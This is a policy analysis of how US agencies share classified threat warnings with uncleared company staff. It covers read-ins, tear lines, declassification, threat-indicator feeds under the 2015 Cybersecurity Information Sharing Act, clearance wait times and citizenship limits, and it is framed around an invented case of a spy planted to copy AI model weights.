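In an invented case, an American agency has a source inside a foreign intelligence service. The source reports that the service plans to get a recruit hired onto the team that stores model weights at an AI company in San Francisco, so that he can copy them. The recruit will apply within two months. His résumé will list three years at Marrowby Systems, a software firm that the service secretly owns and that will vouch for him. Only four officers in the service know the plan. The report is Top Secret, and nobody at the AI company, including its security chief, Nina Castellano, has a clearance.

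Most of the rules on what officials may tell people without a clearance come from three texts: Executive Order 13526, published by the Information Security Oversight Office; the rule that implements it, found in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR); and *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers the feed of cyber threat indicators.

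| Form of warning | What it is | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time read-in | Temporary permission to hear specific classified information | The agencies behind the briefing | No published deadline |
| Emergency disclosure | Release of classified information to someone who remains ineligible for it | An agency head or a designee | At once, with paperwork afterwards |
| Tear line | Part of a report, rewritten to leave out sources and methods | The agency that issued the report | 24 hours if urgent, generally seven days if not |
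| Full declassification | A decision that anyone may read the information | The agency that classified it, or the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence matters | No deadline for warnings |
| Unclassified indicator feed | Automatic delivery of technical signs of an attack | The agency that supplies the indicator | Almost at once after release |

### Read-ins and emergency disclosure

Russian military hackers knocked much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network offline when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American intelligence officials then arranged a classified briefing for executives at other satellite operators. Via Satellite (2022) reported that a "significant number" of them had no clearance and received what officials called one-time read-ons. The FBI had done much the same for bank executives nine years earlier, although Kevin Coggins, a board member of the space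 industry's ISAC, called the 2022 decision "unprecedented". There seems to be no public account of an operator changing its defenses because of the briefing.

At a read-in, Castellano would sign a nondisclosure agreement and might hear everything except who the source is. She would learn the name Marrowby but could not give it to her recruiters, though she could look through the applications herself. If she turned down the one applicant from Marrowby, the service might conclude that one of its four officers had talked, so she would need to agree on a plan with the agency first. She could safely cut the number of employees who can copy the weights, since a company might do that for many reasons.

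Her permission would cover only that briefing. If the agency learned a month later that the recruit would use a different front company, it would have to arrange another read-in to tell her, whereas it could just call back someone with a clearance.

Under Obama's order, officials may disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, but only when somebody's life is in imminent danger or the homeland needs defending. They must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, explain the duty of secrecy and obtain a signed nondisclosure agreement. The government keeps any documents except in extraordinary circumstances. The official must also notify the agency that owns the information within 72 hours, or as soon as the emergency permits, and never later than 30 days. The Department of Homeland Security's own rule, which FindLaw reproduces, shortens the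 30-day limit to seven days. It also lets an official disclose the information first and obtain the signature after the emergency.

A recruit who may apply for a job in two months threatens nobody's life, and officials might doubt that the homeland needs defending from him yet. If the company had already hired him and the source reported that he would copy the weights that night, an official could phone Castellano with the recruit's name. She could shut off his account within minutes, but he would already have been inside the company for weeks.

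### Tear lines

Agencies generally have to include tear lines in intelligence reports about threats, and must write them for the broadest readership that secrecy allows. If a report has none, another intelligence agency can ask for one, suggest wording and appeal a refusal. Only agencies can use this procedure, so Castellano would need one, such as the FBI, to ask on her behalf. The deadlines run from the request, so a report that no agency asks about can go unread by the company it concerns.

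The directive requires an agency to issue an unclassified tear line with any report that contains unevaluated information about a threat to a specific American target, such as her company. But agencies may leave counterintelligence information out of tear lines, and a foreign service's plan to plant a recruit is a clear example. They may also leave out compartmented intelligence, which a report from a source this sensitive would probably be.

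She might therefore receive a one-sentence warning that a foreign intelligence service is trying to place people in technical jobs at American AI companies to copy model weights. She could show it to her recruiters the same day and have them check references more carefully for every job that involves the weights. They still wouldn't know to look for Marrowby. A warning this vague could also lead recruiters who have no other clue to treat foreign-born engineers as suspects.

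### Declassification: Volt Typhoon and the invasion of Ukraine

Under Obama's order, information that still meets the tests for classification is presumed to need protection. In "some exceptional cases" the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the damage, and the agency's head or senior official decides whether it does. A company cannot go to court to force that decision.

If the agency published the whole plan, every AI company could search its applications for Marrowby. But the service would also read the announcement, withdraw the recruit and start questioning the four officers. Castellano's company would be safe from this recruit, but the agency might lose the source who would have warned it about the next one.

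Agencies more often declassify the useful part and publish it as an advisory. In May 2023 American and allied agencies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that was breaking into critical infrastructure. It listed commands the hackers used, so that any technician could search for them. Utilities in CRISP had by then been receiving reports on the group for seven months. In February 2024 the agencies said in a second advisory that the hackers had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years.

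An advisory also has no effect until somebody has time to act on it. Volt Typhoon got into the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, in about February 2023, according to Dragos, a security company that worked with the utility. The hackers were still there when the May advisory came out and when the FBI phoned the utility that November. The utility then got them out with outside help. The FBI didn't have to explain how it knew. The call worked because, unlike the advisory, it was about Littleton's own network.

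Officials also publicly warned companies before Russia invaded Ukraine. In January 2022, CISA, the FBI and the NSA published an advisory on the methods of Russian state hackers. In February, CISA began its Shields Up campaign, which urged all American organizations to tighten their defenses, although the agency said it knew of no specific, credible threat to the country. Russian state hackers still got into Viasat's network. No comparable attack on American power companies or banks became public in the following weeks, but Russia may not have tried one.

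On March 21, 2022, President Biden said publicly that Russia was exploring options for cyberattacks on the United States. The White House said agencies had given classified briefings to more than 100 companies the week before. The people briefed may have heard details that Biden left out, but they got the basic warning only days before the public did.

### Indicator feeds and the 2015 Act

The fastest warnings go from machine to machine. To join the government's Automated Indicator Sharing program, a company signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects the server to its security equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that most of the indicators come from government agencies. Some come from classified operations, but the indicators themselves are unclassified.

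Such a feed could send Castellano's company the internet domain that Marrowby uses for its fake references. Her mail system might then flag a message from that domain without anyone at the company knowing why. But the feed can't carry the plan itself, and it may not help at all if the recruit's references answer by phone.

The 2015 Act gives companies legal protection for this kind of sharing. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against a company for monitoring its own systems, or for sharing or receiving threat indicators, if the company followed the Act. The Act also shields participating companies from antitrust liability and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, they must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat.

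The Act also requires federal officials to have procedures for giving classified indicators to company staff with clearances, and for sharing whatever they can declassify with everyone else (U.S. Code, *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*).

The Act does not clearly cover warnings about a planted employee. U.S. Code (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may harm the system or the information on it. Copying weights from a server would probably count, but sending in a false résumé probably would not. If Castellano spotted the recruit and wanted to warn a rival company, she could not be sure that the Act would protect her if he sued. Her lawyers might argue that she was describing "a method of defeating a security control", which U.S. Code (2024) includes in its definition of a threat indicator. Their argument would be stronger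 if he had already accessed the company's systems.

The Act's future has been in doubt for more than a year. It expired on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it on November 12, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. It was due to end again on January 30, 2026, and a funding bill of February 3 renewed it through September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Another stopgap then extended it to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

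As of early December 2026, the Act is still in force but expires within days, on the same date as federal funding. Senators expect another stopgap funding bill lasting until February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Congress could use that stopgap to extend the Act, as it has done before. The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants limits on government contacts with social media companies in return for a long renewal.

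The lapse seems to have done less damage than business groups imply when they call the Act essential. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change". Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers, which would include AI companies that have yet to set up sharing arrangements. He also wants Congress to expand the Act's definitions to cover AI threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

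Daniel noticed a bigger change at CISA, which was sending fewer alerts. He attributed this to cuts in funding and staff. Faster declassification won't help companies much if the government has too few people to write the warnings.

### Whether to declassify or to clear

Some people would rather declassify information than clear more staff, because the same malware can hit thousands of companies and a briefing for a few executives doesn't warn most potential victims. After the Viasat attack, researchers at SentinelLabs analyzed the malware publicly and found that it was generic and reusable. "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry," Niv David, the cybersecurity director at Ericsson, told the organizers of the satellite briefing.

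An unclassified warning can reach the technician who has to act on it. Karen Evans planned something similar when she took over the Energy Department's cyber office. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, she told Congress she would distill intelligence into reports companies could act on immediately. The Treasury's notices to banks were already unclassified when its auditors reviewed them.

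The objection to giving companies instructions without reasons is that such instructions are easy to ignore. Coggins compared the problem to a neighborhood watch whose best-placed members can tell people to put a better lock on the door but can't mention the burglar. A company that gets hundreds of warnings has to choose which to act on first, but agencies often can't release the facts that would help it choose, such as who the attacker is and how the government knows. FDD (2019), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued for clearing selected company staff in advance so that the government could share such information in time.

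Agencies can fill part of the gap with advice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, accepts that some intelligence may be too sensitive to give AI companies, but says agencies can still share what they have learned from running secure facilities. Agencies have long experience of guarding against planted employees, and could tell Castellano how they split up access so that no one person can copy a secret file, without mentioning the recruit.

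An agency could also hide the secret fact among others. If the FBI sent AI companies a list of 40 suspicious employers that included Marrowby, Castellano's recruiters could check every applicant against it, and the service would have more trouble working out who had talked. The FBI would need 39 other names that belong on the list and an official willing to accept the remaining risk.

The first premise therefore looks weak when the secret is a technical sign of an attack, which agencies can usually share without revealing their sources. It is stronger when the secret is a plan that only four people know, because almost any useful detail could expose the source. Even then, Castellano needs to hear the secret only if it would let her do something that her uncleared colleagues could not do with a vaguer warning.

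## What cleared executives and analysts can do with what they learn

A classified warning doesn't protect a company until someone changes a system because of it. Before that happens, a cleared person has to hear the secret and believe it, find the money or authority to act, and give instructions to staff who have no clearance. The argument for treating these clearances as a precedent for AI companies assumes that utilities, banks and carriers did this often enough to improve their defenses. Menna, who wrote about clearances while working at a bank, called them "a means to an end". She said people had focused heavily on issuing more of them faster, but not enough on getting the right information to the right person in time.

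### From a secret to a new firewall

Suppose American intelligence officers break into a foreign hacking group's server and find a tool that gets through a certain model of firewall by exploiting a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. A utility in Ohio has that model at 60 substations, and officials invite it to a classified briefing.

If the chief executive, Paul Reyner, attends the briefing, he can approve $3 million for new firewalls that week. But the model number is one detail in an hour about a foreign state's intentions, and he doesn't know what equipment his substations use. He may leave convinced that the threat is serious and spend the money on staff training instead.

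If Dobbs goes, she recognizes the model at once and can ask the briefers whether switching off remote access would block the tool. But she can't approve $3 million, and without remote access the utility would have to send crews to the substations by truck. The head of operations, who has no clearance, wants to know why he should do that, and she can only tell him that she has a good reason.

| Step | Chief executive | Security manager or analyst |
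|---|---|---|
| Hear the secret | May get an overview with little technical detail | May get the detail, if an official has nominated her |
| Believe it | Often can't tell whether it applies to the company | Can compare it with the company's equipment |
| Find money or authority | Has both, within limits set by the board | Has to persuade someone who may have no clearance |
| Instruct uncleared staff | Can give an order without a reason, but perhaps the wrong order | Can give the right instruction, but staff may put other work first |
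| Change the system | Relies on others to confirm the work | Can check the work herself |

The company could seek clearances for both Reyner and Dobbs. They could then discuss the briefing, but only in an approved room, which their utility doesn't have. It would be simpler for Reyner to promise in advance to back any urgent request Dobbs makes after a classified briefing, up to a set amount. The head of operations would then get a precise order from someone he has to obey. Reyner would have to trust Dobbs's judgment without knowing the secret.

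Even a correct order can tip off the hackers if 30 utilities carry it out in the same week. The briefers might ask the utilities to replace the firewalls gradually so that it looks like a routine upgrade, but this would leave some substations exposed for longer.

Federal departments have trouble acting on classified information too. The Commerce and Justice departments said they could not use indicators from classified sources to protect their unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer them, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's joint report of December 2025. Both departments have cleared staff, but being cleared to read a malicious address on a classified screen doesn't give them a way to load it into an unclassified firewall.

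### What the head of a listed company may say

The problem is harder if the secret concerns the company itself. Suppose Reyner's utility is publicly traded, and officials tell him that a foreign intelligence service is already inside its network. They know this from a source they have to protect. He may repeat it only to people cleared to hear it.

Reyner wants $20 million from his board to rebuild part of the network, and none of the directors has a clearance. If the officials agree, he can say he attended a government briefing. He can also point to public advisories about similar attacks, as long as he doesn't hint that one of them describes the utility. A director might reasonably refuse to approve $20 million on that basis, since directors are supposed to question such requests. If one of them already had a clearance, that director could hear the same briefing and tell the others that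 the request is justified, without saying why.

In a 2019 memo, FDD reported that the tension between companies' duties to their owners and the government's security needs was evident throughout an exercise. FDD wanted companies to be ready for what the government might ask of them in a crisis.

Reyner may tell his engineers to look for an intruder, but he may not tell them what he heard. Searching the whole network could take weeks. Searching only the billing server, where the officials say the hackers are, might take an afternoon. But if the hackers are reading staff email, an order to search only the billing server would show them what the government knows. He could ask the officials to approve something in between, such as a check of every server that accepts logins from outside. The engineers would then reach the billing server within days and have an ordinary reason for looking at it.

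A chief executive who learns in a classified briefing that hackers are in the company's network can't tell shareholders about the briefing. But a listed company's public statements must not mislead investors, and writing that hackers "could" get in could mislead them when the executive knows they already have. The lawyer who would normally advise on the wording probably has no clearance. The executive also can't safely sell shares in the company.

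The best solution is for the engineers to find the intruder themselves. What they find in the utility's own logs doesn't belong to the government, so the company should be free to report it. The company can then tell its board and shareholders about the intrusion without revealing the source. If the engineers find nothing, Reyner has to go back to the officials before the next public filing and ask what he is allowed to say.

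### What agencies and industry bodies told the auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 14 agencies, two ISACs, four sector coordinating councils and a council of state and local governments about sharing threat information. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) lists the six problems that at least a third of these 21 bodies raised.

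| Problem | Agencies (of 14) | Other bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 |
| Late sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Companies sharing little voluntarily | 9 | 0 |
| Lack of information that companies can act on | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

The answers partly depend on who was speaking. Nine agencies complained that companies share too little, but none of the other bodies did.

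Transportation Department officials said that when other agencies hold classified briefings on certain threats, only companies with cleared staff can attend. This doesn't show that the companies that attended did anything useful afterward.

The auditors asked open-ended questions and counted what people brought up. A council that didn't mention classification might still have called it a serious problem if asked directly. The auditors also spoke to industry bodies rather than individual companies, so the counts can't show how often a briefing led to a repair.

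GAO found that the government wasn't trying to measure this either. The White House's 2023 plan for carrying out its cybersecurity strategy had eight initiatives on threat sharing, including a review by the Director of National Intelligence of whether more people at critical infrastructure companies needed clearances. None of the eight had a measure of whether it had improved anything. The White House cyber office agreed with that finding but disagreed with GAO's recommendation to add such measures.

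The National Infrastructure Advisory Council called for faster clearances in 2017. It wanted the owners of the most critical systems to be able to reach a SCIF within an hour of a major threat or incident. Dobbs might not make it in time if the nearest one were in another city. The council also recommended faster declassification and temporary financial incentives for companies to upgrade their systems. Its members include industry executives, according to King & Spalding's *Presidential Council Releases Infrastructure Cybersecurity Report And Recommendations*. They knew the obstacles firsthand, but they were also asking for benefits for companies like their own.

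### Hundreds of new clearances, few classified indicators

The inspectors general of seven agencies report every two years on sharing under the 2015 Act, and their conclusions have changed little. For 2017 and 2018, they found progress but said classification was still a barrier, according to C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019). For 2021 and 2022, they also found both improvement and continuing problems, Government Executive (2024) reported. In their latest report, published in December 2025 and covering 2023 and 2024, they again found that sharing had improved but barriers remained.

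The latest report also counts the clearances that agencies authorized so that they could share threat information with companies:

| Agency | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | 256 | 396 |
| FBI | 12 | 19, of which seven were still under investigation |

Both DHS figures are below the 550 nominations a year that CISA expected for its private sector program. The FBI also gives some company staff short-term access after a shorter background check.

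Yet the agencies gave companies very few classified indicators. In 2024 only the Justice Department, of the seven agencies, shared any classified threat indicators or defensive measures with the private sector. DHS authorized its 396 clearances in a year when it shared none. The clearances may still have been used, because a briefing about a foreign government's plans may contain nothing that meets the Act's definition of an indicator. But the inspectors general did not report how many of the newly cleared people attended a briefing, or what their companies did next.

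They judged that the agencies' sharing of information with one another was generally timely and adequate. They counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible". An agency with a good reason for the delay could therefore take a month and still pass, although the hackers might have finished by then. The Treasury's network defenders said some information from CISA had reached them weeks or months after the hackers were active.

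The inspectors general interviewed officials and, where needed, tested examples of shared information. They list no interviews with companies. With these methods, they could check whether agencies had followed the Act, but not whether anyone outside government was safer. The Treasury's own audit has the same limit.

### Why CISA gave up on classified indicators

CISA used to run two systems that relied on classified signs of an attack. One, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, checked activity on companies' networks against both classified and unclassified signs. The other protected civilian federal agencies. Automated blocking avoids most of the steps that cause trouble for Reyner and Dobbs, because a machine can block a malicious address without anyone having to persuade the head of operations.

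CISA shut both systems down in December 2023 and moved to an unclassified service. According to the inspectors general, CISA concluded that classified indicators had proved "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted". This is the clearest official judgment on whether such secrets are worth the effort, and it comes from the agency that runs the main clearance program for companies.

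But it was hardly a fair test for companies, because only about 15 organizations were using the company service in October 2022, according to GAO. The low enrollment was part of the reason for closing the service. The word "assumed" also suggests that CISA had never properly counted the successes. Utilities seem to have had a better experience with CRISP, which sends them unclassified warnings instead.

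The unclassified alternative also has problems. The number of users of CISA's automated indicator feed has fallen 65% since its 2020 peak, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025). But DHS received more than 10 million indicators and defensive measures through the feed in 2024, up from about 1 million in 2023. The Commerce Department said many of those it received lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant. The Energy Department said its industry partners were tired of receiving so many.

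A good classified briefing could tell Dobbs which ten of those 10 million to worry about. So could an unclassified note from an analyst who had seen the classified information, if the agency were willing to write one.

### Whether the briefings contain anything new

Many companies find the government's information stale or vague. Officials of one sector council told GAO that what agencies share can be too general to use, and asked that bulletins and briefings include specifics such as malicious indicators. Another council said the FBI sent a notice in March 2022 about attacks on election officials that had happened five months earlier. The notice wasn't classified, so a shortage of clearances can't explain the delay.

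An executive can still learn something from a briefing that repeats the news. Reyner may have read a dozen articles saying that foreign hackers want to cause blackouts. If an intelligence officer tells him that the government has direct evidence of this and explains how good it is, he has a better reason to spend $3 million on firewalls this year instead of in five years. For Dobbs, who already took the threat seriously, the same briefing is close to useless unless it includes the model number.

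The most useful new fact in an intelligence report would often be the name of the target. Intelligence agencies normally hide the names of American companies in their reports, so other officials have to ask for them. The Transportation Security Administration, which works with airlines, railroads and pipelines, told GAO that it had trouble getting these names. As a result, it couldn't warn some companies that hackers had targeted them. More clearances at the companies wouldn't have helped, because the agency didn't know which ones to brief.

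As another answer to the complaint, the Council on Foreign Relations brief proposed that companies help set intelligence priorities. The 2023 White House plan gave the National Security Council until December 2025 to agree on a way for sector agencies to state their needs.

Briefings have also become more regular. Under a program that President Biden started and President Trump continued, cleared industry officials get a classified briefing about current threats on the first Wednesday of each month. A water industry representative told Cybersecurity Dive that these were better than earlier briefings. That is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion and doesn't show what anyone did after the briefings.

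### Regulation, money and size

If banks are better defended than other companies, clearances may explain little of the difference. In *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) studied why the government's security partnerships have worked better in some industries than in others, using public documents and interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior company managers. The main predictors of success appeared to be how much cyberattacks threatened the companies' own operations and how much pressure regulators put on the companies.

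Banks would have strong financial and regulatory reasons to fix a security flaw even if none of their staff had ever attended a classified briefing. A bank that can't process payments starts losing money and customers within hours, and its regulators can punish weak security.

Regulation matters, perhaps because companies don't bear all the damage from their own failures. Atkins and Lawson (2022) argued in *Integration of Effort* that the government's interests only partly align with those of critical infrastructure owners. If hackers cut power to half of Ohio for a week, Reyner's utility would lose a week's sales and probably face lawsuits, but hospitals, factories and households would bear much of the damage. He could understand the secret perfectly and still decide that his shareholders shouldn't pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. A regulator, unlike a briefer, can order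 him to install the new firewalls anyway.

People interviewed about a partnership they designed or joined may overstate what it achieved. But this study compared industries and looked for reasons their results differed, whereas the federal reviews mostly counted activities and complaints.

Clearances might still help indirectly. Atkins and Lawson found that cooperation requires a lot of trust, often built through personal relationships and repeated contact. In the GAO review, 20 of the 21 agencies and other bodies said that strong relationships helped them share information. Meeting an FBI agent she can phone at midnight may help Dobbs more than the secret she learns at a briefing. If so, regular unclassified meetings could provide much of the same benefit, and people without clearances could attend.

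Size is another possible explanation. The companies that take part in these programs tend to be large and can afford more security staff with or without government help. CRISP was open to more than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas companies in June 2022, but only 68 took part, according to GAO. Any difference between those 68 and the rest could partly reflect how much money they have.

The bias could also make the briefings look less effective than they are. Foreign hackers have more reason to attack a large utility than a small one, and officials are more likely to nominate people at companies that hackers already target. Cleared companies might then suffer more intrusions than others even if the briefings work well. They might also detect a larger share of their intrusions, which would raise their count of reported attacks.

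### The missing comparison

No public study seems to compare similar companies with and without access to classified information. The evidence for the second premise therefore consists mainly of interviews, officials' accounts and a few cases, such as the early warning about Volt Typhoon. This evidence makes the premise plausible, especially when government analysts turn secrets into specific instructions, but it doesn't show how much any company's defenses improved because an employee had a clearance.

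The government could find out whether classified briefings help companies defend themselves, and it could do so without revealing much. After a briefing about a known flaw, CISA could use its existing scans of internet-facing systems to check how quickly companies fixed it. It could then compare companies that had someone at the briefing with others of similar size under the same regulator. Where a flaw isn't visible from outside, incident reports might help. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, although they can report only the intrusions they find.

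The comparison would be fairer if chance decided who had access. Officials sometimes nominate people at two similar companies in the same month, and one gets a clearance before the other. If an important briefing about a flaw took place between the two clearances, CISA could check whether the first company fixed the flaw sooner. One pair of companies would prove little, but DHS authorized 652 clearances over 2023 and 2024, so it may already have records of enough pairs.

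## How quickly clearances are issued, and who can hold one

In the invented case of the planted recruit, the report came in two months before he applied for a job at the AI company. If an official had nominated Nina Castellano, the company's security chief, for a Top Secret clearance on the day of the report, and she had waited as long as the average defense contractor does now, she would have received it about six months after he applied. She might have gotten a one-time read-in sooner, but a clearance mainly helps people who already have one when a warning arrives. The third premise of the argument from precedent, that clearances reach the right people in time, therefore depends on how long the government takes to issue them, whom it may clear, and how long those people stay in their jobs.

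### Waiting times since the backlog

In September 2017 the government had a backlog of more than 700,000 background investigations. GAO (2018) added the clearance process to its list of high-risk federal programs in January 2018. Karen Evans, who ran the Energy Department's cyber office, put the number of people waiting at 800,000 and said she would "not be able to fix the clearance process", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DOE's Evans delivers update on cyber initiatives, stresses whole-of-government, public-private approach*.

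The longest series of figures covers defense contractors getting their first clearance:

| Period | Top Secret | Secret | Cases in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 533 days | 220 days | Fastest 90% |
| January–March 2018 | 543 days | 259 days | Fastest 90% |
| October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days | Fastest 90% |
| Reported in September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |

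The 2017 figures come from the National Background Investigations Bureau's *Timeliness Performance Metrics for Submission, Investigation & Adjudication Time* (2018). The next two rows give official figures reported in ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Processing Times Continue to Creep Upward* (2018) and *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The newest averages include the slowest tenth of cases, which the older ones left out, so the rise since late 2025 may partly reflect the change in counting, as ClearanceJobs pointed out.

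The wait for a Top Secret clearance fell by 57% between late 2017 and late 2025, but the wait for a Secret clearance fell by only 29%. Bank staff nominated by the Treasury typically get Secret clearances, so their waits have probably fallen by a smaller percentage than those for Top Secret clearances.

Across the whole government, agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of first Top Secret clearances in early 2025, against a goal of 114 days, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress. *DCSA Processing Times* (Jones) notes that the government first published an average of 104 days for Secret clearances in the last quarter of 2025, then changed it to 92 without explanation. Contractors waited 156 days in the same quarter. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) attributes the gap between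 the contractor and government-wide figures to the many military recruits in the government-wide average. The contractor figures are probably a better guide for a bank or an AI company.

Some of the older data was also wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness figures it checked, which agencies had reported for one quarter of 2024, were inaccurate, a third by 20% or more, mostly because of a faulty method of calculation. Many of the waiting times the government reported to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 were therefore too low. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from October 2024 onward.

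### Whether utility and bank staff wait longer than contractors

There seems to be no published waiting time for people nominated through the DHS private sector program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the government's background investigations, so the investigation probably takes about as long for these nominees as it does for contractors.

Her total wait is likely to be longer. The contractor figures start when the questionnaire is submitted. Before that, Dobbs has to meet an official willing to nominate her, and her nomination has to pass DHS's first screening. If those steps take two months and the rest takes as long as it does for a contractor, she will wait eight and a half months for a Secret clearance.

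The few individual cases on record don't establish how quickly clearances are issued. In July 2026 a DHS official told SLTPS-PAC, the committee that advises on the program, that a Texas police officer on a child exploitation task force had been waiting eight months for a clearance. DHS considered the clearance process a significant and complex issue, but planned to leave it for a later phase instead of giving it to the committee's first working group.

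In 2017, Dave McCurdy, who led the American Gas Association, told the Senate that he had applied for an Energy Department clearance "well over a year ago" and still didn't have it, Kyzer reported. He already had a Defense Department clearance, so the rules on accepting other agencies' clearances should have spared him most of the wait. A wait that long was not unusual for a new applicant, since contractors were then waiting 15 months or more for Top Secret.

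Interim clearances can greatly shorten the wait. In October 2018 the Defense Department made interim decisions in about 20 days, while full clearances took 15 to 18 months, according to DISA, its information technology agency. DHS can also give its nominees interim clearances, though it doesn't seem to publish how often or how quickly it does so. If DHS matched the Defense Department's 2018 pace, Dobbs could attend a Secret briefing within a month of submitting her questionnaire.

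### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 changed

In March 2018 the government began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of its vetting system. The reform sorts investigations into three tiers by the risk of the job. The middle tier covers Secret and L clearances, and the high tier covers Top Secret and Q clearances and access to compartmented intelligence. The reform is also replacing periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert officials to anything new.

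Investigations have become much faster. By the end of March 2026, DCSA took an average of 44 days to investigate the fastest 90% of Secret-level cases and 57 days for Top Secret, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). (The council is the federal body in charge of the reform.)

But faster investigations moved much of the delay to the next step, adjudication, in which officials read the file and decide whether to grant the clearance. In late 2017, a contractor's Top Secret case spent 466 days with investigators and 20 with adjudicators. The figures reported in September 2026 were 97 and 126 days. As investigators worked through their backlog, they sent more files than the adjudicators could handle. A DCSA official told NISPPAC that about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were stuck at that stage by March 2026. About 98% of applications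 and reinvestigations succeed, so most of these people would eventually be approved.

The government hopes to let computers approve the simplest cases, which would leave adjudicators more time for the hard ones. That depends on a new IT system that the Defense Department originally expected to finish in 2019 and now expects to finish in 2027. Czyz reported that the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the older ones through 2024, and planned to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. Partly because of these delays, the target for completing the whole reform has moved from 2026 to 2028.

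Continuous vetting generates alerts that officials have to review, and their number rose from about 30,000 a quarter in 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Some alerts require an investigation, and the number of these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). These cases helped push total pending investigations from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. That is still far below the 2017 backlog, but new applicants may soon wait longer for an investigator again.

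### Citizenship

Only American citizens can get a security clearance, so green card holders do not qualify. Naturalized and dual citizens are eligible, although close relatives or property abroad may lead to more questions.

Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, makes a narrow exception for noncitizens. An agency with a compelling reason may give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific program, project, contract or similar arrangement. The person may see only what the government could release to their country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life. A British engineer on a classified project might qualify, but a Chinese engineer almost certainly would not. The exception fits a general briefing about hackers poorly, even for the British engineer, because the briefing isn't tied to a specific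 project.

The citizenship requirement matters more to AI companies than to a utility in Ohio, because AI companies recruit researchers worldwide. They don't appear to publish how many of their staff are U.S. citizens, so it's hard to judge how large the problem is. Suppose ten people at Castellano's company understand how it stores model weights, and four of them are foreign citizens. Officials could still nominate any of the other six. But if one of the four designed the storage system, officials can't tell her how foreign hackers plan to get into it. Castellano then has to work out what to ask her, and can't explain why he's asking.

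An AI company can more easily choose a citizen as its security chief, who can receive warnings about spies, than replace its best researcher. Citizenship rules are therefore less of an obstacle to those warnings than to classified discussions of what the company's models can do, which may need particular scientists to take part.

### Moving to another company or agency

When a cleared person changes jobs, the government's finding that they can be trusted, called eligibility, stays on record. They lose access, which is permission to read classified information for a particular job. If Castellano moved to a rival AI company, an official would have to sponsor her there before she could attend another briefing. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, she would need a new initial vetting decision only after more than five years away from cleared work.

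DCSA takes about two days to approve a clearance transfer within the Defense Department. The council does not yet have reliable figures for transfers between other agencies, where problems seem more common. GAO found that some agencies mistrusted others' clearance processes, and it recommended a plan to address their concerns. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* page, job applicants should expect the process to take 9 to 12 months, and an existing clearance may not shorten it. That process can include a polygraph and a psychological exam, so it is more demanding than the one Dobbs goes through.

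An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also stop a transfer. Contractors told the government in September 2026 that people with open alerts often kept working in trusted positions but were held up when they tried to transfer, and that nobody could tell them when the alert would be resolved.

### Rooms outside Washington

A new clearance holder still needs an approved place to read classified information. State and local agencies share information about threats at fusion centers, and DHS counts about 87 of these with rooms approved for Secret information. DHS also places intelligence officers in fusion centers to brief companies as well as police. The FBI showed in 2013 that it could brief bankers by classified video at more than 40 of its field offices.

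Compartmented intelligence requires a SCIF, and the rooms at fusion centers are generally approved only up to Secret. There seems to be no public list of the SCIFs that company staff may use. DHS is planning a web page partly to answer recurring questions about SCIF access, so people outside government evidently have trouble finding out. An AI executive in San Francisco might need to borrow a SCIF at a federal office or a defense contractor, or fly to Washington.

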